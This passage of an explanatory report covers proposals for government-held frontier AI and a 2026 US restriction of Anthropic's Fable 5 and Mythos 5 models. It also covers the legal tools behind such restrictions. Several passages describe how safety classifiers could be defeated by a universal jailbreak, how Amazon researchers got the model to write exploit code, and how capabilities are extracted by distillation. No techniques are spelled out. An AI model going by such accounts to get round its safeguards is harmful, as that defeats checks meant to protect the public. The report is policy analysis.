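# Demands to release a state-held frontier AI to citizens, industry and allies

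## What is a state-held frontier AI, and who would ask for it?

A state-held frontier AI is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time whose release a government controls. No government is publicly known to have one to itself. Private companies build the leading models and sell access to them. Since 2024, several commissions, researchers and politicians have proposed moving the most capable systems into public hands. One hope behind these proposals is that a government, with no products to sell, could withhold a dangerous model until it was safe. Whether a government could keep withholding it depends on those who would want the model: its own agencies, domestic companies, voters and allied states.

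### Weights and access

A trained model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer arrives at them by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million at the time of writing, and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. But copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

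Most companies therefore sell hosted access. The weights stay on the company's machines, and the customer sends requests and receives answers over the network. The company can log a request, refuse it, or close the account. A developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead and gives up all of those controls. A demand for "access" to a government's model could mean either arrangement, and the difference matters a great deal to a government worried about misuse.

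### How a state could come to hold a model

The most direct way for a state to hold a frontier AI is to build one. Much of the current debate goes back to the first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China. The report urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary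 would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

Neither action addresses who could use the result. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the "first mover", that the work would run through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The proposal that started the debate was therefore about speed, and the idea that a government project would be patient came from elsewhere.

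Governments have so far built smaller projects. The Genesis Mission, which the US Energy Department has led since November 2025, combines the national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for scientific research. Its executive order compares it with the Manhattan Project in urgency, but as an article from the Alexander Hamilton Society points out, it has no mechanism for using companies' ability to build at scale. Switzerland's public institutions built Apertus, a language model that is not at the frontier but is free for anyone to use and build on. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier, 2026) presents it as an example for Canada to follow.

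A government could also take over a private developer. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the US government to seize the AI companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a less overt use of the same law, in which the government would compel companies to accept its contracts and steer scarce computing hardware to its own project. This could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else, though legal opinion is divided on whether it would work. Milder proposals stop at part-ownership, such as the 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*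 (2026), which opposes all of these measures, calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft". Soft nationalisation might not produce a state-held model, because shares alone need not give the government control over release.

Finally, a government can leave the company in private hands and control only the release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum. Mandatory reporting and testing come early, followed by government permission for some deployments, then classified development and priority access for the military. The analysis predicts that Washington will stop short of ownership unless there is a crisis. The closest direct evidence for the subject of this report is also a case of controlled release. In June 2026 the US government temporarily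 restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of a model by the company Anthropic. The case is only partly comparable to a state-held AI, because the government was restricting a private company's product, and that company had customers and investors who could complain.

### Why a government might be able to wait

The argument for restraint starts from the fact that a company pays for a model first and has to earn the money back later. According to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so the company has very little time to do this. A company that spends a year on testing may lose most of that time, and a rival that tests less will take its customers. Belfield names market competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves as the forces that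 push companies to deploy quickly, and adds that companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they might cause. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what unrestrained corporate development would do, but in Schneier and Sanders' account the market turned both into the kind of company their founders had feared.

The legislature would fund a government project, so the project would have no sales or share price to protect. It could finish a model, test it, and withhold it until the evidence of safety was good enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but outlines how it would exercise restraint: risk thresholds at which work must stop, checkpoints that the project passes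 only with a positive case for safety, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to refuse the training of a new model.

But this argument removes only one reason to hurry. A national project would still feel pressure to get ahead of other countries, as Belfield notes, and the Commission's programme was explicitly for "racing to" AGI. Keeping a model from the public also doesn't make it harmless, since its developers can misuse it and thieves can steal it while it is being used internally.

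Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the fullest treatment of the choice between one project and several. It starts from the same premise, that a single project would have no commercial need to sell, and treats this mostly as a drawback. They argue that competition gives people better technology sooner and for less money. Without it, the rest of the world would get less access to systems that could shape people's lives far more than a chatbot does. A single project would also concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, the project would be closer to the president, and a small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself, which would raise the risk of a coup.

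On other matters they find it hard to tell whether the effects would be good or bad. A single project would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also slow a race and companies sometimes compete on safety. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead over China and so buy time for caution. But it might equally prompt China to centralise, and a government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. A single project should be harder to steal from, but it would attract more serious attempts at theft.

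Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be secure enough, if regulation fails to slow a race between companies, or if China cannot speed up much. They could also be wrong if someone designs a reliable way for a single project to sell access, though they have seen nothing convincing, or if the risk of losing control of AI outweighs the other considerations. They put the chance of catastrophe from losing control below 10 percent, lower than many of their colleagues do. They are more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other.

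They remark that a single project could have rules obliging it to share, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell the results, but that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A government could drop them, just as it could drop a rule against sharing. Politics rather than the market would then decide who gets the model, and the outcome would depend on who can put pressure on the project.

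### Who the project would answer to

Of those who would ask for access, the government's own agencies are closest to the project. Military and intelligence officials want the best models inside secure networks, on terms they can set themselves. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and The Cairo Review interprets the resulting dispute as one over who draws the line between safe use and necessary use. A private vendor can refuse and accept the consequences. The head of a state project would find it harder to refuse, because they would work for the same president as the defense secretary and would have to argue against colleagues who can cite national security and who may control part of the project's budget. Agencies also tend to get access early. In June 2026 the press reported that the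 National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks while the company was keeping that model from the general public.

Domestic firms would want to build products on the model, but the AI developers among them would not want a subsidised rival. These developers have bargaining power because the project could hardly do without them. In Kuiken's version, the companies do the work under contract, and they own most of the chips and employ most of the people. Other businesses can turn to Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier in performance. American companies were freely selling their own models at the time. Withholding the state's model would presumably make the Chinese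 ones more attractive, and The Cairo Review expects the same effect from any increase in Washington's discretion over releases. If the state's model could do things that no Chinese model can, firms would want it more, but their threat to leave would be weaker.

Voters' demands are harder to predict. They may want new medicines, better public services, protection for their jobs or a share of the money, and some would be glad if the model were not released. They can apply pressure through elections and, through Congress, the budget. Many advocates of public ownership want it for the sake of openness. Schneier and Sanders expect publicly owned models to become "open, transparent and responsive to the demands of the public". A government that took over the labs with these advocates' support would struggle to explain to them why nobody could use the resulting model.

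Another argument for wide use is that it strengthens the country. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a country gains more from spreading AI through its economy than from inventing it, and that a secret military project would feed public suspicion. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because it lost the public's trust even though, by their count, it killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They would model a national programme on Apollo, the civilian and very public effort to reach the moon. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, so not all who demand openness are outsiders to the security establishment.

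Allied governments would want access for their own agencies and industries, and some assurance that nobody in Washington could switch it off. They can help fund a project whose cost may reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Some are also home to companies the project would need, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. Belfield favours a joint project partly for these reasons, and accepts that allies would in return have claims to access and a say in decisions. One precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which partner countries joined in three tiers. A country's tier reflected what it paid and determined how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft. The AI holder would have less control in one respect, because an ally, once given the model's weights, could copy them overnight, unlike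 an aircraft.

### From secret use to published weights

These groups are asking for different things, and a government could satisfy some without satisfying others. The possible degrees of release form a ladder.

| Step | Who can use the model | Where the weights are | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | The project's own staff | With the project | Yes |
| Agency-wide use | Officials across government | On government systems | Yes, against the wishes of agencies that have come to rely on it |
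| Approved partners | Selected companies or allied governments | With the project if hosted, otherwise with the partner too | Yes if hosted; with a copy, only if the partner cooperates |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who signs up | With the project | Yes for future use, but not for what users have already taken from it |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Everywhere | No |

The government can technically reverse the first four steps as long as the weights stay on its own machines. The restriction of Fable 5 showed that a model can be removed from public use after its launch. But the government can't take back capabilities that others have already copied through hosted access. Developers can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted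 from American models in this way. Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive over time as users build the model into their work.

Publishing a model is the one step that no later government can undo, although it matters less as newer models overtake the published one. Forethought uses this in a proposal to stop any leading project from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Each sale would be permanent, but buyers would always get a weaker model than the one the project kept.

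## What happened when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use three days after their launch, and lifted the restriction 18 days later. Also in June, it persuaded OpenAI to offer its next model first to about 20 approved customers.

### From Project Glasswing to the executive order

Anthropic was the first to restrict the technology. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company thought a general release too risky. It gave access only to selected companies and agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model. By early June about 200 firms were taking part, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model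 cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

The announcement alarmed Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad because of its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company is contesting in court.

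On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out a week after the order was signed.

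The same order also encourages wider use. It instructs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

An earlier draft of the order had given the government up to 90 days for its review. In late May, the White House called off a signing ceremony to which it had already invited AI executives. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. The version he later signed was nearly identical, but it cut the 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security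 Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the cut reportedly followed lobbying. The order of events is consistent with that account but doesn't establish whose objection led to the 30-day limit. The review was optional in any case, and the government had not yet withheld any models when the period was shortened.

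### The launch and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with hacking. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

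The arrangement worked only as well as the classifiers did. Uren (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards in general) would have given every Fable user the abilities of Mythos. British government testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one.

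Anthropic later confirmed, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

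That much is on the record, but accounts of how the finding reached the White House come mostly from unnamed sources. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on Thursday 11 June with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. The government may have prompted Amazon to act, since a source told Politico that it had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so a wish to hurt a competitor is not an obvious motive.

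According to another anonymous claim, reported by Semafor, officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. This would make the government's alarm easier to understand, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Nolan (2026) describes both accounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

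### The letter of 12 June

The two sides describe that Friday differently. Sacks wrote publicly that the government acted reluctantly, after Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. Officials told reporters that they had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The two sides also disagree about the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, while an official told Axios that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined.

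The contents of the letter are better established, because both Reuters and Bloomberg saw copies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without an individual licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the words "until further notice". The letter was an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item, and Lutnick based it on a 2018 export control law. He cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Neither news agency reported any technical evidence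 in the letter.

Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the ban extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

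Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that it would comply, but it disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

### How access came back

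Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials almost every day. Tom Brown, a co-founder, dealt with Lutnick, while Amodei kept out of the way. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this reduced friction. A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to show it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged its changes inadequate (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). The official said the company then made more changes, which the heads of the agencies involved gradually approved.

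The government first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios, which saw the letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to a Semafor report quoted in Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026). Fable 5, the version designed for the public, remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if officials were judging users more than models, because they knew who the listed institutions were.

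On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence either, but the government still influenced access to the model, because Anthropic was coordinating with it about which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments from Lutnick's letter that Anthropic had made by then: to look for and deal with security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and provided no hearing or appeal.

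Anthropic's announcement said the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research. Part of this extended existing practice, since the company had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years.

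### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The source also said OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's shutdown, so the request was not simply a reaction to it.

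OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and began with a preview of the model for a small group of partners. The company did not want such arrangements to become "the long-term default", because they kept its best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted this one as the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI judged the model to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

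CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also talked with Lutnick and Bessent. He called the exchange a "collaborative back and forth" in an interview covered in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

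Officially, OpenAI had never needed permission. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outcome as a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that only companies decide when to release. But in a public post about Fable 5, reproduced in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. OpenAI had also just seen its main rival lose its two best models overnight. Even if the request was legally voluntary, refusing it would have carried an obvious risk.

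| Model | 9 to 12 June | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions | Approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion |
| Fable 5 | Public | No customers | No customers | Public |
| GPT-5.6 | Unreleased | Unreleased | About 20 approved customers | Public from 9 July |

### Did the government get a fix or give in?

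The administration says it lifted the restrictions because Anthropic fixed the problem, and some evidence supports this. US officials told the company during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had met their security concerns, and the new classifier does block the technique that had worried them. One unnamed official also said that CAISI and the NSA rejected the first set of changes. If so, the government was not just looking for an excuse to lift the restrictions, but the official had an interest in making the process look rigorous.

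The fix was small compared with the danger Lutnick had cited, which was that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. The classifier blocked one technique, which Anthropic says had produced nothing that weaker, publicly available models could not. Officials must also have accepted that users would find other jailbreaks, because Anthropic had said so publicly. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the protections that were in place when Lutnick acted.

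Within two days of the restriction, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter against it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, and European politicians began to talk about dependence on American AI. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the evidence behind his decision and the criteria for reversing it. They requested a reply by 26 June. The partial exemption came that same day, though this may be a coincidence. No published account describes an official changing position because of any of these complaints.

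A negotiated fix is the most likely explanation. If Sacks's account is right, the government had asked for a repair at the start. It got one, along with promises about future releases that the executive order had left voluntary. Pressure could still have affected how much of a repair officials would accept, and how quickly.

The 18 days are a poor measure of how long a government can resist demands for access, because this government wasn't trying to resist for long. Sacks said he hoped Fable 5 would return to general release as soon as possible. An administration that believed a model was too dangerous for anyone outside to use might have resisted the same complaints for longer.

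Fable 5's users also knew what they had lost, but few people outside a government project would know what its unreleased model could do. GPT-5.6 is a somewhat better comparison because the public had never had it, but its developer had already said it would release the model within weeks, and agreed to the delay partly to secure that release. Industry did not press only for release, since the warnings that led to the shutdown came from Amazon and other companies.

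The partial exemption is probably the part of this episode most relevant to a state-held model. Two weeks after restricting both models on national security grounds, the government let more than 100 institutions use the less protected one, because defenders needed it to find flaws before attackers did. Banks, utilities and software companies could make the same argument for access to a model the government built itself.

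## What law lets a government keep a model back?

The Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic because Anthropic owned the models. To restrict a company's model, officials need a statute that gives them power over its property, and Congress has not written one for AI. A government that owned a model could keep the weights on its own machines and classify them, which would make it a crime for an employee to pass them on.

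### Classification and restricted data

Most American secrets depend on an executive order, which a president can issue without Congress. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official may classify information whose disclosure would foreseeably damage national security, if the official can describe the damage. The information must fall into one of several categories, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own, control or have commissioned the information. A model that companies built under a government contract could meet this last condition. Fable 5 did not meet it, because Anthropic built the model for its own customers.

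Classification is better at keeping a model from outsiders than from other officials. Anyone with a security clearance and a work-related "need to know" may see classified material, and a general-purpose model could help with almost any official's work. The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security, or to classify anything in order to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. Officials could easily justify classifying the weights of a model that can break into networks, but would find it harder to justify classifying a cancer drug the model had designed.

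The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, creates a stricter kind of secret. Its "restricted data" category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on their use in generating energy, unless the government has formally removed the data from the category. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government has read the definition to include ideas that private citizens develop without ever seeing a classified document, and the Act lets the attorney general ask a court to stop them from publishing.

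A general-purpose model as a whole is not restricted data, although part of what it has learned might be if its developers trained it on weapon designs. Congress could create a similar category for the weights of any model above a certain level of capability, no matter who trained it. If the courts allowed it, officials could then treat a company's model much like one the state owned.

### Secrecy orders on patents

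The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already applies to private work. If the head of an interested agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both the application and the patent, according to a Patent Office notice (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) gives the penalty for disclosure as a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Inventors can seek compensation, but Hansen notes that they would struggle to prove the value of something that never reached the market.

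Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies had obtained 356 new ones that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. Hansen gives a more recent total of 6,543. He says that only 18 of the orders in fiscal 2025 applied to private inventors without government ties, and that most cases seem to involve companies developing something with the government.

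In fiscal 2024, agencies lifted fewer than one in a hundred of the secrecy orders in force. The government can evidently keep inventions secret for a long time when few people know they exist. But a secrecy order depends on somebody applying for a patent, and an AI developer doesn't need a patent to run a model or sell access to it. The Act could suppress a training method that a company tried to patent, but it would not stop the company from releasing a model.

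### The two grounds for the June letter

The remaining tool is export control. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of dual-use items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as fairly common in the chip trade, where BIS typically tells an exporter that it needs a licence to supply particular Chinese customers. BIS often follows these letters with a public rule.

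News Times reported that the letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties. These applied only to supplying foreign nationals, because supplying an American at home is not an export. Export law would therefore give the holder of a state model a reason to refuse allies and foreign companies, but not its own citizens.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two legal grounds the letter cited. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read this section as requiring. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the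 law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licences, don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't explain why the department could skip the steps in the section it had cited.

The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But it knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose. The government could reply that a Chinese agency can open an account from anywhere and hide who it is. That argument is reasonable for anonymous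 customers but weak for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

Both grounds also require that export law cover the model. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick's letter did not name that item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had avoided this problem by listing certain model weights as controlled, but the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

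### Is hosted access an export?

Fable 5's customers had hosted access and never received its weights. BIS had said for years that this kind of service was not an export. Mayer Brown counts three advisory opinions saying so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website after the letter went out. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's position allowed a company to run software on an American server and let foreigners use it over a network, so long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

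An agency can reverse an advisory opinion, and the government has at least one plausible argument for doing so here. A language model produces new material for each user, and some of that material could itself be controlled technology. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over all AI models. On that reading, an answer containing working attack code might be an export even if ordinary hosted access is not. But the letter went much further than this argument supports, because it also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 to draft contracts.

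A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle much of this. It would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' network access to any item covered by the 2018 Act if the secretary found that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists it as pending in the Senate. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

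This evidence is good but not conclusive. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. The debate was also mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. Even if the bill became law, officials would still have to show that a model is a covered item.

In November 2026, BIS itself acted on rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule works even if network access is not an export, because shipping a chip abroad plainly is. Wiley concludes that BIS's old position survives in a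 narrower form. The rule also deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's listing for model weights.

Five months after the letter, BIS had written a general rule on remote use of chips but none on access to models, though it could still send another letter. Kessler warned in his July testimony that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers don't take the voluntary route in the June executive order.

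### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the letter came from an Anthropic customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

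Legion faced a difficult case even with the three advisory opinions in its favour, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can only bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted entirely outside their authority.

Lutnick then withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the complaint, and a judge might now dismiss it as moot, meaning that no live dispute remains. This happened when the arms maker U.S. Ordnance sued the State Department. The department changed its decisions during the appeal, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal and erased the lower court's opinion because it saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat what it had done. Legion could argue that its case is different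 because Lutnick explicitly kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. But Anthropic had complied with the letter on the evening it arrived, before Legion sued.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government tried to use the Atomic Energy Act against people who had never had access to its secrets. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article and sent a draft to the Department of Energy for fact-checking. The department replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and in March the government sued.

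American courts very rarely allow a "prior restraint", an order that stops publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against The Progressive. He doubted that the magazine's article would let just anyone build a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country do so faster, and wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were historical, and that no statute had authorised an injunction against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one against The Progressive.

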